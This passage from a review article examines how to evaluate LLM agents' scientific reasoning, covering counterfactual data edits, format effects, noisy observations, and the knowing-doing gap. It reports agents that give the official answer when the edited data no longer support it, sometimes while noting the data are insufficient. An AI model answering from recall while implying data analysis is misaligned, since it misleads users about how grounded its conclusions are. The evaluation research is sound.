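| Some evidence ignored | 68% | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| A hypothesis left untested | 53% | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| No belief ever updated | 71% | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| A belief revised because evidence contradicted it | 26% | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% | 13% | 2% | 6% |

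The 68% figure is the share of traces in which an agent left at least one piece of evidence unused, not the share of evidence ignored. Longer investigations offer more chances for this, which may be why Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest agent, appears to have ignored evidence more often than GPT-OSS-120B and also revised its beliefs more often.

The labelling rules also count every tool result as evidence, even a list of files. A good scientist would ignore many such results. This could explain why the rate was higher for routine procedures (82%) than for tasks that required testing hypotheses (60%), where ignoring evidence would matter more.

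A larger problem is that the labelling was done by Claude, a language model that was also one of the three agents under study. The count of ignored evidence depends on missing arrows, and Claude was told to leave out any arrow it was unsure about. It also saw only 20 messages at a time, so it could easily miss that the agent used a piece of evidence much later. Each missed arrow can make the agent look more careless than it was.

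One of the published examples seems to contain this mistake. An agent trying to identify a molecule requested a list of candidate isomers (molecules with the same formula but different structures) and received 20, including the correct one. Ríos-García and colleagues present the list as evidence that the agent ignored. But a few messages later the agent wrote "Looking back at the isomers list" and used the list, although badly, when it decided to focus on candidates with a certain chemical group.

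Three experts reviewed the labels on 25 traces. They agreed with Claude 95.7% of the time and with one another 92.6%. These figures are high mainly because the experts accepted nearly every label. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that corrects for chance, was just 0.07 among the experts, so they rarely agreed about which labels were wrong. Ríos-García and colleagues prefer a measure that adjusts for such lopsided data, and it gives 0.85. The experts seem to have judged only the labels that Claude supplied, in which case neither measure would reveal many missing arrows.

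An appendix to the same article also gives different rates: 88% for ignored evidence in both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, and 4% and 1%, respectively, for revision after contradictory evidence. The exact percentages deserve less trust than the general finding that agents often leave evidence unused and hypotheses untested. That finding is plausible, and two other experts who annotated 773 traces by hand found similar weaknesses in validation.

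### What a required format costs

Requiring a model to write its explanation in a set format, such as JSON, can change how it reasons. If it reasons worse as a result, a test of its explanations will partly measure the effect of the format. Labelling the explanation after the model has written it doesn't affect the reasoning.

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) compared free-form answers with answers in JSON and three other formats, on questions in mathematics, science and logic. All six open models did worse on average when asked to use a format, by 0.9 to 6.6 percentage points. When software also enforced the format by blocking any text that would break it, the losses ranged from 2.3 to 8.7 points, so most of the harm came from the request itself. Three newer closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost little or nothing when asked to use a format.

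*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite for three open models on school arithmetic. Asking for JSON had little effect or helped, while enforcing it lowered scores by between 1.2 points (Qwen3-8B) and 25.3 points (Llama-3.1-8B). Question difficulty may explain part of the disagreement. Lee and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B, and merely asking for JSON lowered its score on competition mathematics by about 9 points.

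*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) argues that a format does the most harm when a task is close to the limit of the model's ability. On hard mathematics problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did equally well with and without a detailed JSON form, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% without the form to 52.5% with it. When Fan asked Haiku to cover the same points in ordinary prose, it scored 80.7%, so the length of the instructions accounts for only a small part of the drop. Much of the rest occurred because Haiku ran out of space before finishing its answer, but GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points even with plenty of space.

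Using JSON may also lower the accuracy of stronger models. On problems from a mathematics competition, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell from 96.2% to 91.0% with JSON, although the difference is only seven answers out of 133. Fan also cites an analysis by Yuan and colleagues that found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

These studies all measure whether the answers are correct, but not whether a form makes the stated reasons more or less true, which matters most here. Researchers could test this by giving models the same task with and without a form and checking the claims from both versions in the same way.

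For now, the safest approach is to let the model reason freely first and then fill in the record before it sees the result of its action. Lee and colleagues found that separating the two steps recovered most of the lost accuracy, and Fan found that it recovered 80–87% for the two models that had lost the most. In *Constrained Decoding* (2026), models that had already reasoned in prose did at least as well giving the final answer in JSON as in plain text. However, the record then becomes a second explanation, in which the model may leave out a bad step or replace it with a better one. Researchers should therefore keep the original reasoning and compare it with the record.

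A model can also fill in a field merely because it is empty. In an extreme example from Lee and colleagues, software forced GPT-5.4-nano to answer in XML (another format with labelled fields). The model sometimes filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of doing the calculation. Its accuracy in mathematics fell by 59 points.

In the cloud study, some failures, such as insufficient evidence, were more common in answers that included the correct fault. Riddell and colleagues explain that the models had to give three hypotheses, so they often added weak ones when they had only one or two good ones. A better form would let the model submit fewer hypotheses and enter "unknown" when it has no evidence. The researcher should then report how often the model uses these options, since it could avoid errors by leaving everything blank.

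Requiring a model to fill in a reasoning field sometimes helps. On logic puzzles, the open model OLMo 3.1 32B gave a quick guess with no reasoning in 16% of its free-form answers, and the required field prevented this.

No format guarantees that an explanation is consistent. In the VERA experiment, between 50% and 69% of each model's records failed the check for inconsistent verdicts, even though they had the right format. In one record, Claude Sonnet 5 stated that a pointer was null and that the next step used it, but marked the rule against using null pointers as satisfied. This is further evidence against Chacón Sartori's assumption that his JSON format ensured coherence. But the fields make such contradictions much easier to find. VERA caught the null-pointer contradiction with a fixed rule, while a language model that judged the explanation as a whole found nothing wrong.

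## Changing the evidence while the task stays the same

A model can fill in a form without contradicting itself, describe the data correctly, and still have got its answer from somewhere else. Zhang and Li (2026) argue in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* that nobody can rule this out by studying a single run, however closely.

In their proof, two hypothetical agents analyse the same dataset and produce identical runs, with the same code, comments and answer, A. If someone then edits the data to support B, one agent switches to B and the other still answers A. A judge who has seen only the original runs has to give both agents the same mark, although only one agent's answer depends on the data.

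The proof works because it allows any imaginable agent, however odd. A single run of a real model can still be good evidence, though not proof, because a model that runs a suitable calculation and reports a number it could hardly have guessed has probably used the data. Zhang and Li's own test has the same limit, since two agents could agree on every version of the data tested and differ on the next. But each extra version rules out some ways of reaching the right answer without the evidence.

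### Three edits to one dataset

Zhang and Li mainly used BAISBench, a collection of multiple-choice questions about published biology studies. Each question comes with the study's data, which record how active each gene is in individual cells. One question asks which gene the researchers used to identify endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The options are PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 and PAX7, and the official answer is PECAM1. For this question, the method works as follows:

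1. **Fix a reference statistic in advance.** For each of the four genes, Zhang and Li take its average activity in endothelial cells and subtract its average in all other cells. The gene with the largest difference is the one the data support. In the original file, this is PECAM1.
2. **Preserve the evidence.** In one edited version, they shuffle the order of the cells and genes and rename the cells and donors. The data still support PECAM1.
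3. **Withdraw the evidence.** In another version, they delete PECAM1 from every part of the file, so the data can no longer settle the question.
4. **Reverse the evidence.** In a third, they swap the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 in every cell, so the data now support PAX7.
5. **Check every edit.** They recompute the statistic on each file to confirm that the edit did what it should.
6. **Remove clues.** During development, one agent discovered a swap from a file name stored inside a compressed file. Some files also contained summaries that still reflected the original data. Zhang and Li therefore pass every version, including the original, through one program that drops the summaries and writes all the files in the same way.
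7. **Run the same agent on each version.** It gets identical instructions, a fresh workspace and no web access. It has to give an answer, a confidence level, and a judgement of whether the data support the answer.

They call the edited files *verified counterfactuals* because they have confirmed the right answer for each version, or confirmed that there isn't one. This is laborious, and few questions allow it. Of the 193 questions in this part of BAISBench, only 22 could be decided with a single statistic. For four of those, the original data did not support the official answer, which left 18.

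### Evidence-grounded accuracy

*Evidence-grounded accuracy* (EGA) is the share of answers that meet three conditions. The agent answers correctly on the original data. When the evidence disappears, it changes its answer or reports that the data are inconclusive. When the evidence reverses, it switches to the option that the data now support.

The table shows five invented questions. The correct answer to each is A, and the reversed data support B.

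| Question | Original data | Evidence withdrawn | Evidence reversed | Correct | Evidence-grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A, "the data cannot decide" | B | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | A | C | B | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | A | A | B | Yes | No |
| 4 | A | A | A | Yes | No |
| 5 | D | C | B | No | No |

The agent's accuracy is 4/5 (80%), but its EGA is 2/5 (40%). Zhang and Li also report a strict version, in which the agent has to state that the answer cannot be determined from the withdrawn data. Only question 1 passes, so the strict EGA is 1/5 (20%).

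The answers to question 3 fit a process of elimination. Deleting the evidence for A leaves the evidence against the other options in place, so the agent can still reach A by ruling them out. The answers to question 4 fit recall, because nothing in the data affects them. Zhang and Li describe elimination and recall only as patterns of behaviour, because they don't observe what went on inside the model.

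An agent that guesses at random among four options will be right a quarter of the time, but it will meet all three of EGA's conditions only 1/4 × 3/4 × 1/4 of the time, or about 5%.

### How much of the accuracy depended on the data

Three Claude models answered 95% of the 18 questions correctly on average, and 83% when they received only the question and some background, with no data. Their average EGA was 41%. Two GPT models did similarly. Each model ran three times on every version.

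| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy without data | Followed the reversal | EGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

The harmless edits, shuffling and renaming, serve as a control. The Claude models gave the same answer after these edits in 98% of cases, as often as when they ran again on the original file. The other changes in their answers therefore came from the evidence rather than chance.

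Claude Haiku 4.5 was the least accurate model but had the highest EGA, partly because it often changed its answer when the evidence was missing without saying that it was missing. On the strict version, every model scored between 17% and 28%. With so few models and questions, the order in the table is not reliable, but the drop from accuracy to EGA is large for every model.

In the hamstring example, Claude Opus 5.5 noticed the deletion and wrote that "PECAM1 is not in the dataset's gene list", but still chose PECAM1 as "the only option left". All 16 runs on this question, across all the agents, including a specialised biomedical one called Biomni, gave the right answer on the original data. Only three, all by Haiku, reacted to both the deletion and the swap, and eleven answered PECAM1 on every version of the data.

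The question is which gene the researchers used, and deleting a gene from a file does not change what they did. PECAM1 is therefore still the right answer to the question as written, but it isn't evidence that the agent can analyse data, which is what the benchmark is supposed to measure.

Requiring a choice also pushed the agents towards the official answer. In 35% of the runs with withdrawn evidence, the Claude models stated that the data were not enough to determine the answer, but in 84% of those cases they still gave the official one. When Zhang and Li added the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer", the models chose it in 57% of all runs with withdrawn evidence and never on intact data. The credit they earned on withdrawn evidence fell from 77% to 31%. The extra option had much less effect on reversed evidence, where the data do support an answer.

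Medical cases show a similar gap between being right and responding to the evidence. In *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents*, Turk (2026) edited the records of 224 cancer patients, for example by changing a tumour test result or adding a treatment that had failed, and specified in advance how the recommended treatment should change. Of six models, Grok 4.20 agreed least with a panel of oncologists on the original records but responded best to the edits. GPT-5.4 ranked fourth on agreement and last on response to the edits. With only six models, a disagreement this strong between the two rankings is quite likely to arise by chance (p = 0.36), so the results for individual models are more informative than the overall reversal.

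Turk's study also shows why edits need checking. No model scored above 17.2% when he changed whether a patient had had surgery, but medical reviewers judged 29 of 49 such cases incoherent. Deleting the surgery from one part of a record can leave other parts that still imply it, so a sensible reader might conclude that someone forgot to enter the operation. The models also scored poorly on the coherent cases, so bad edits don't fully explain the low scores.

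### Scores that reward ignoring the evidence

Zhang and Li tested the scoring as well as the agents. After a reversal, a good score should rank a run that follows the data above one that does not. The benchmark's own score ranked such pairs correctly only 11% of the time, counting ties as half. This is almost inevitable, because the benchmark scores each answer against an official answer that the edited data no longer support.

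Language models acting as judges had a better chance because they saw a shortened record of the agent's code and results as well as its answer. But they also saw the official answer, and nobody told them that the data might have changed. Claude Opus 5.5 got the order right 12% of the time and GPT-5.6-Sol 10%. Zhang and Li then told the judges that matching the official answer was not enough and that the agent's own analysis had to support its conclusion. This raised the figures to 83% and 73%, so the judges could assess grounding but did not do so by default.

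A question about tooth decay shows how the stricter instructions changed the judge's scores. It concerned a gene in deeply decayed teeth, but the edited data contained no cells from such teeth. Three agents each reported that the samples were missing but still gave the official answer, and the benchmark gave all three full credit. The judge, Claude Opus 5.5, gave each agent 7 out of 10 under the usual instructions and 3 out of 10 under the stricter ones.

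An agent can also follow the evidence and still score zero. Zhang and Li used four genetics problems with computer-generated data, about which the models had little prior knowledge. In one, swapping two groups of samples changes the correct answer from 2.40 to −2.40. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 1.87 on the original data and −1.87 on the swapped data. The answer changed sign, as it should have, but both answers were too far from the correct values, so the model scored zero twice, the same score it would have got by ignoring the swap and answering 1.87 both times.

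### When a scientist should distrust the data

If a well-known marker of one cell type appears in another, a biologist may reasonably suspect an error in the file, and an agent that keeps the textbook answer could be doing the same. Zhang and Li accept that this can be good practice, but they doubt that it explains their results, for two reasons. First, most runs that kept the official answer after a reversal never mentioned a conflict. Second, the Claude models followed reversals that look biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of cell types, only slightly more often than reversals overall (67% against 61%).

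The second reason is fairly convincing. The first is harder to reconcile with the agents' own judgements of their evidence. Agents claimed that the data fully supported their answer in only 13% of the runs that kept the official answer, compared with 84% of the runs that followed the reversal. An agent that reports partial support or none has noticed a problem, even if it does not describe it.

The gene RHO makes the light-sensitive pigment in rods, the eye's night-vision cells, but in one case Zhang and Li had altered the data to move its activity to the cones, which detect colour. Claude Sonnet 5 found RHO about 70 times as active in cones as in rods, concluded that the column "looks mis-annotated", and gave rods as its answer "from known biology, not from the RHO data". EGA counts this as a failure, even though the model correctly suspected that the column was wrong.

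Zhang and Li object that agents apply such scepticism only to evidence that contradicts the expected answer. They may be right, but testing this would also require strange data that favour the expected answer, to see whether agents question those too. Replacing the gene names with codes made the agents far more likely to follow a reversal, which shows that they can read the data. But it also prevented them from using the knowledge that would justify distrusting the data.

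*Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (2026) edits tables of facts, such as country populations, and sorts the answers into those that match the edited table, those that match the real world and those that match neither. Adding a category for answers that give the real-world fact but report that the table conflicts with it would separate justified distrust of the table from a failure to read it.

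### A puzzle box with better and worse observations

Zhang and Li changed what the evidence supports. Zenkri and Brock instead kept the right answer the same and changed how accurately the model can observe its situation. Their puzzle box consists of two sliding bars and two levers with two possible positions each. The model receives a new observation after every attempt to move a part, and it has 20 steps to free one particular lever.

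The model was o1, an older reasoning model from OpenAI. It had ten trials with each of three kinds of input: camera images, camera images with depth information, and an exact written list of the parts' positions. It solved eight of ten trials with each kind. It reached the eighth success by step 11 with camera images and by step 15 with the exact list. Results with depth images mostly fell in between. A simple strategy modelled on how people solve such puzzles solved all its trials using the exact list, so the list contained all the information needed.

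The better input therefore seemed to slow the model down. Zenkri and Brock found that the model misjudged the result of its last action in 21.7% of steps with camera images, 26.8% with depth images and 4.9% with the exact list, where it only had to read the text. They suspected that the misjudgements were somehow helping.

These results only weakly support that idea. If misjudgements helped, depth images should probably have led to the fastest solutions, but plain camera images did. Also, with ten trials per input, the difference between 11 and 15 steps depends on when a single trial, the eighth success, finished. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026) suggests the opposite. Two agents doing household tasks together in a simulator needed 1,742 simulation steps instead of 3,041 when they always knew where every object was, although their success rate stayed at 76.9%.

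### Wrong reports that raised the success rate

Zenkri and Brock then tested their suspicion in a simulation without a camera or robot. GPT-4o, another older model, received written descriptions of the box, but the software sometimes reported the opposite of what an action had done, such as that a part had not moved when it had. They tried seven error rates from 0% to 60%, with 30 trials at each rate.

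The model solved 7 of 30 trials (23.3%) when the reports were accurate. When 40% of the reports were wrong, it solved roughly 20 of 30, about 2.85 times as many. It solved fewer at higher error rates. A difference this large would rarely occur by chance, even allowing for 40% being the best of six error rates.

It's tempting to conclude that the model reasoned better with vaguer evidence, but the reports contained almost no evidence to reason with. If a part is equally likely to move or stay put, the outcome has an uncertainty of 1 bit. A report that is wrong 40% of the time leaves

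−0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 ≈ 0.442 + 0.529 = 0.971 bits.

The report therefore supplies about 0.03 bits, and the observability gap is 0.97. If one outcome is more likely than the other, the report supplies less. Twenty such reports supply at most 0.6 bits, which is less than one reliable answer to a yes-or-no question. If later descriptions of the box corrected earlier errors, the model had somewhat more information, but never more than accurate reports would have given it, so the gain cannot come from better use of evidence.

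The decline at higher error rates supports this conclusion. A report that is wrong 60% of the time carries as much information as one that is wrong 40% of the time, because a reader who knew the error rate could reverse the report. The model still did worse at 60%, so its success did not track the amount of information.

### Breaking out of loops

Zenkri and Brock's explanation is that wrong reports stop the model from repeating itself. Trying to move a blocked part changes nothing, so the model receives the same description as before and tends to make the same choices again. A false report changes the description and may lead the model to try something else. They counted a trial as containing a loop if a sequence of three or more actions occurred at least twice. With accurate reports, about 80% of trials contained a loop. The loop rate was lowest at the 40% error rate, about 26% lower than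 with accurate reports. Higher loop rates went with lower success (correlation −0.69).

The explanation is plausible, but this measure of loops is a poor test of it. A trial ends when the model solves the puzzle, so successful trials are shorter and leave less room for repetition. Loops would therefore be more common in failed trials even if they did no harm. Loops as defined here are also likely to occur by chance. By a rough calculation, picking among four parts at random for 20 steps would repeat some sequence of three about three quarters of the time. Comparing only the first few steps of every trial would be better. A direct test would keep the reports accurate and prevent the model from repeating a sequence. If success rose as much as it did with the false reports, loops would be the likely cause.

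Newer agents still get stuck this way. *TIDE* (2026) found that most of the models it tested often repeated the same failed actions, and that models improved less on tasks where they looped more. *DeLoop* (2026) found that agents kept repeating calls that returned the same result even when they had a summary of their past actions, so forgetting doesn't fully explain the repetition.

Bad observations don't generally help agents. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) found that corrupted tool results usually damaged performance badly, and did more harm than garbled user requests. In *Hypothesis-Driven Skill Optimization for LLM Agents* (2026), an agent learned from records of its own attempts, each labeled a success or a failure. Reversing 20% of the labels left its later success rate almost unchanged, at 47.6% compared with 47.4% without the reversals, and the paper explicitly avoids calling the noise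 beneficial. False reports probably help only when an agent is stuck and almost any change would be an improvement.

Zenkri and Brock are also cautious about their results. Both models came from one company and are now well behind the best models. The physical experiment used a single box with one layout. The simulation used a different and much weaker model than the robot did, so they treat it as evidence for a possible mechanism rather than an explanation of the physical results. The model also had to give a short reason for each move, but they did not score these reasons. Scoring them would show whether the extra successes came with worse explanations.

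### Studies close to the missing experiment

Chacón Sartori suggested degrading the signals in his tuning task. A full test would degrade them in stages and score the explanations and actions separately at each stage. No published study seems to have done all of this, but several have done part of it.

Among studies of models' actions, *Prior or Feedback?* (Chan and Mora Jimenez, 2026) comes closest. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had 20 attempts to choose settings for training a network that predicts how a physical system, such as a moving wave, changes over time. The researchers returned to intermediate points in these searches, shuffled the scores among the settings the model had already tried, and asked for its next choice. As a control, they kept every score with its original setting but changed the number format, for example from 0.0129 to 1.29e-2.

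Shuffling the scores changed the next choice in all 18 searches, typically by about as much as completely changing one of the twelve settings. Rewriting the numbers had no overall effect. The model's choices evidently depended on which settings had received which scores. The model also started with useful knowledge, since its first choice, made before it saw any scores, typically beat 91.7% of randomly chosen settings. This is better evidence than Chacón Sartori's for how a model combines priors with feedback, and it counts against his description of models as "one-shot reasoners". But it does not show that the model's response to the scores was sensible, and Chan and Mora Jimenez did not grade its reasons.

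Two other tuning studies withheld signals altogether. Huai and colleagues hid intermediate results, which lowered Qwen3-32B's average score from 0.148 to 0.052, on a scale where 0 matches the standard settings and 1 matches the published result. *ATTUNE* (2026) describes an agent that speeds up language model training. When the agent received each run's final score but no logs or profiling data, its average improvement fell from 88.0% to 73.4% for one model and only from 49.4% to 47.5% for another. Both studies compare just two levels of information, and neither scores explanations.

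*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) covers diagnosis much more thoroughly. Zhu and Pu generated records of automated office tasks in which one component sometimes picked the wrong document or order, and the mistake surfaced only several steps later. They then showed five models the same records with different kinds of information hidden. With the full records, the models identified the step where the mistake began in 33.8% to 97.2% of cases, depending on the model. When the records left out what each component had decided, all five models failed to identify that step in every case. Yet with several kinds of reduced record, the models could still tell almost perfectly that something had gone wrong.

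Four of the five models found the origin of the mistake at least as well without the tools' inputs and outputs as with them. Zhu and Pu suggest that details from later steps can distract a model from the earlier mistake.

The study also included pairs of records with different origins that looked identical once certain details were hidden. The observability gap between the two possible origins is 1 by construction, so the only justified answer is that the evidence is insufficient. The models were instructed to abstain in these cases, but when most of the other details were visible, Claude Opus 5 named a single origin in 12.5% of them, GPT-5.5 in 87.5%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max in all of them. None of the models made this mistake when the records contained very little information, so the amount of detail may be what makes a model overconfident. The models only had to diagnose the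 fault, not repair it, so the study can't show how a model's diagnoses and actions differ.

### A design for the missing experiment

The tuning task needs a known cause, which a designer can provide by planting a fault. Suppose she trains a small image classifier with one of four equally likely faults: the learning rate is too high or too low, or the measures against memorising the training images are too weak or too strong. She can then hide measurements in steps. In an idealised version, the gaps would be as follows.

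| What the model sees | Faults it cannot tell apart | Observability gap |
|---|---|---|
| All measurements | None | 0 |
| Training and validation loss throughout | Learning rate too low, measures too strong | 0.25 |
| Training and validation loss at the end | Those two and learning rate too high | 0.59 |
| Validation loss at the end | All four | 1 |

Real measurements would overlap more, so she should estimate the gaps by training many networks with each fault. At every level, the language model has the same moves and the same number of rounds. It names the fault or answers that it cannot tell, predicts what its change will do, then makes the change. She scores the diagnosis against the planted fault and the change by the network's accuracy on new images, and compares both scores with those of random choices.

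She also has to make sure the hidden information doesn't reach the model another way. *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) reports such a leak in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. At each step, an agent receives a description of what it sees and a list of permitted actions. The list offers "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4" only if the bowl is there, so it reveals the same fact as the description. The best of six models won 91.8% of games normally and 74.6% when every description was blank. When the descriptions were blank and the list also contained false options, it won 23.9%. A tuning agent could get information from a similar leak if, for example, the software offered gradient clipping only when the gradients were large.

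Two further conditions would address problems from the earlier experiments. In one, the model receives measurements from a network with a different fault. A diagnosis based on the measurements should change to match them, as in Zhang and Li's reversals. In the other, the designer changes irrelevant details of the model's input text, such as the order of the measurements, without changing the information. If this improves the model's actions as much as adding noise does, then noise is helping by breaking up repetition.

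The experiment would need more trials than Zenkri and Brock's. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 60% and 80%, the designer needs about 80 independent runs at each level, which is feasible with a small classifier. She should also repeat the experiment on a less familiar task, because *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) concludes that feedback helps models in familiar areas but can mislead them in unfamiliar ones.

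If Chacón Sartori is right, the model's diagnoses should get much worse as it sees less, while its actions hold up better because rules of thumb still work. The model would diagnose better than it acts when it sees everything, and this order would reverse when it sees little. If the order never reverses, the reversal he found probably came from the other differences between the compiler-hint and network-tuning tasks.

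## Whether a correct diagnosis guides the action

An importer runs out of stock while its port is congested. The model that places the orders may have failed to identify the congestion, or it may have identified it and still ordered badly. Both failures can lead to the same shortage, so the outcome isn't enough to tell them apart, and they need different remedies.

When a model works out the right action but then does something else, researchers call it the *knowing-doing gap*. In an example from *PaperGuide* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a small model searching scientific papers may correctly conclude that the answer is in another section, then repeat the search it has just made. To measure the gap, researchers have to score what the model knows separately from what it does.

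### A task with a known best choice

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested this with a *multi-armed bandit*, a standard problem about learning from trial and error. The model has 50 presses on a row of buttons to collect as much reward as it can. Each button gives a random reward around its own average, which the model doesn't know. If the model always presses the best button so far, it may never discover a better one.

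A well-known rule called UCB (upper confidence bound) handles this by giving each button a score and pressing the highest. In a common version, the score is

average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the total number of presses and n is the number of presses of that button. The second term is a bonus for buttons that the player knows little about. Suppose that after 12 presses, button A has paid 0.5 on average over ten presses and button B has paid 0.3 over two. A scores 0.5 + 0.70 = 1.20 and B scores 0.3 + 1.58 = 1.88, so the rule presses B. An untried button has an infinite score, so the rule tries every button at least once.

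Schmied and colleagues told Gemma 2 27B, a mid-sized open model from Google, to write out this rule, calculate the scores and then act on them. They counted the reasoning as correct if the button the model scored highest did have the highest score under the rule. They called the action optimal if the model pressed that button, and greedy if it pressed the top-scoring button of those it had already tried.

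The reasoning was correct 87% of the time. When it was correct, the model still made the greedy choice in 58% of cases and the optimal one in 21%. (The article's introduction gives 64% for the greedy choices.) By these definitions, the two choices differ only when the top button is one the model has never tried. So the model typically failed by working out that an untried button should come next and then pressing one it had already tried. When Schmied and colleagues made the model try every button at the start, it did almost as well as UCB.

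Gemma 2 dates from 2024, and models that reason at length may have less of this problem. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) tested whether models call an outside tool when a task requires one. Its measure is the share of cases in which a model judged the need correctly but acted wrongly, minus the share in which it judged wrongly but acted correctly. The difference was 42.58 points for one version of Qwen3-235B and 1.96 for the version that reasons first. A difference near zero could also mean that both kinds of mismatch are common and cancel out, so the two separate shares are more informative.

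Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, suggest one possible cause of the gap. Sometimes the best policy is to act at random with certain probabilities, and models are bad at this even when they understand the policy. In one test, a model guards four servers, inspects one at a time, and is told to choose each with equal probability. If it did so, an attacker who studied its habits would succeed 75% of the time, because the model would inspect any given server a quarter of the time. Against three Gemini models, the attacker would have succeeded 96.6% to 99.9% of the time, because each model almost never inspected one of the servers.

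This weakness is real, but it can't explain the bandit result, because a model following UCB presses the button with the highest score and never has to choose at random.

### STOCKTAKE and its fair reference policy

The bandit study works because a formula identifies the right button, but most practical decisions have no such formula. Deb and Krishnan designed STOCKTAKE, a simulated importer, so that a computer could still work out a reasonable standard for good decisions.

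The model manages the stock of one product for 26 weeks. Six hidden processes affect its costs: demand, the health of suppliers, freight prices, port congestion, product quality and the state of the Suez Canal. Each moves at random between normal and stressed conditions. The model sees only symptoms, such as waiting times at the port. Some symptoms are ambiguous even to a perfect reasoner. For instance, the first week of a canal closure produces the same reading as a false alarm.

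Shipping a unit by sea through Suez costs $4 and takes three weeks, while air freight costs $15 and arrives the next week. A unit of unmet demand costs $20, and holding a unit costs $1 a week. The model must submit an order with a written rationale before the simulation advances, so every run produces 26 statements of the model's diagnosis.

Deb and Krishnan compare each run with two policies. The simple one ignores all the symptoms and orders enough each week to bring the stock, including units in transit, up to a fixed target. The target covers average demand over four weeks plus a safety margin:

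20 × 4 + 1.67 × 4 × √4 ≈ 93 units

Here 20 is the average weekly demand, the second 4 (in the margin term) is its standard deviation, and 1.67 reflects how much more a missing unit costs than a spare one.

The other policy is the *fair reference policy*, which receives only the observations that the model receives. It keeps a probability for every possible state of each process and updates these probabilities every week. For example, a clear port has a 6% chance of starting to back up in any week. If the next reading is three times as likely from a port that is backing up as from a clear one, the probability rises to (0.06 × 3)/(0.06 × 3 + 0.94), or about 16%. The policy then simulates about 200 possible futures, tries a short list of actions in each, and picks the action that is cheapest on average.

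A fair comparison matters because some earlier benchmarks used a reference policy that could see the hidden state. A model could do worse than that policy because it made bad decisions or only because it lacked the information.

The skill score shows how much of the saving between the two policies the model achieved:

skill = (cost of simple policy − cost of model)/(cost of simple policy − cost of fair reference)

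On the first seed, the simple policy cost $9,101, the reference averaged $6,932 over 20 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5 spent $8,539. Its skill was (9101 − 8539)/(9101 − 6932) = 0.26, so it achieved about a quarter of the possible saving. A model that does worse than the simple policy has negative skill.

Another language model, GPT-5-mini, read each rationale and listed the problems it named. A period of stress counted as detected if a rationale named the right problem at any point after the period began. Deb and Krishnan ran four models on 50 seeds each, finishing in July 2026.

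| Model | Stress periods detected | Average delay (weeks) | Average skill | Cheaper than simple policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 | 0.62 | 42 of 50 seeds |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.49 | 40 of 50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 | −0.13 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 | −0.23 | 28 of 50 |

The models detected nearly the same share of problems, but their costs differed greatly. The two with negative skill named the problems slightly faster than the other two. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's low average skill comes partly from a few runs with very high costs, since its median skill was 0.15.

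The written rationales show models erring in opposite directions, by ordering too little or too much. In week 16 of the first seed, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly identified port congestion and skipped its sea order. By week 22 it had been out of stock for two weeks. It still ordered nothing because 104 units were in transit, even though the congestion it had diagnosed was holding them up. The reference policy kept placing modest orders, which arrived once the port cleared. On another seed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro overreacted to a two-week canal closure. It locked in its freight price for four weeks, flew in extra units, and ordered 80 more, although it sold about 20 a week and already had 117 in transit. Its skill on that seed was −1.45.

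In 87% of the seeds where prices spiked, GPT-5.4 never fixed its freight price, even though it mentioned the spikes. It seemed to do too little, but it also had the best average skill, so leaving prices alone may often have been right.

### How far STOCKTAKE separates knowing from doing

Deb and Krishnan also report how often a week ended in a stockout even though the model had named a real problem. The rate was 24–34% overall, and 34–43% on seeds where long port congestion overlapped with rising demand. They caution against ranking the models by this rate. Weeks with a diagnosed problem ended in a stockout about twice as often as stressed weeks without a diagnosed problem (34% against 19% for Claude Sonnet 5), presumably because severe problems are easier to notice and more likely to cause a stockout. A stockout may also result from a decision made weeks earlier.

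A model with a low rate can still perform poorly. Grok 4.5 had the lowest rate, but it spent so much that it did worse than the simple policy. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) found something similar in cancer treatment. The gap there consisted of cases in which a model mentioned the right option but didn't commit to it. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a small gap of 3.1% because it committed to a treatment more readily, but it often chose the wrong one.

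Deb and Krishnan disclose that the reference policy has access to the true probabilities behind the simulation, such as how long port congestion tends to last, while the models received only a description in words. Part of a model's shortfall could therefore be due to missing information. This doesn't affect comparisons between the four models, which all received the same description. The reference is also not the best possible policy, and models beat it in 33 of the 196 runs with a usable score.

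Each model ran only once per seed, so the results for single seeds are unreliable, though the differences in average skill are large. The grader may also have made errors. A second model agreed with it on the exact list of problems in only 43% of 100 sampled weeks, but on the real problems in 89%. Both checks of the grader used runs from the first 20 seeds.

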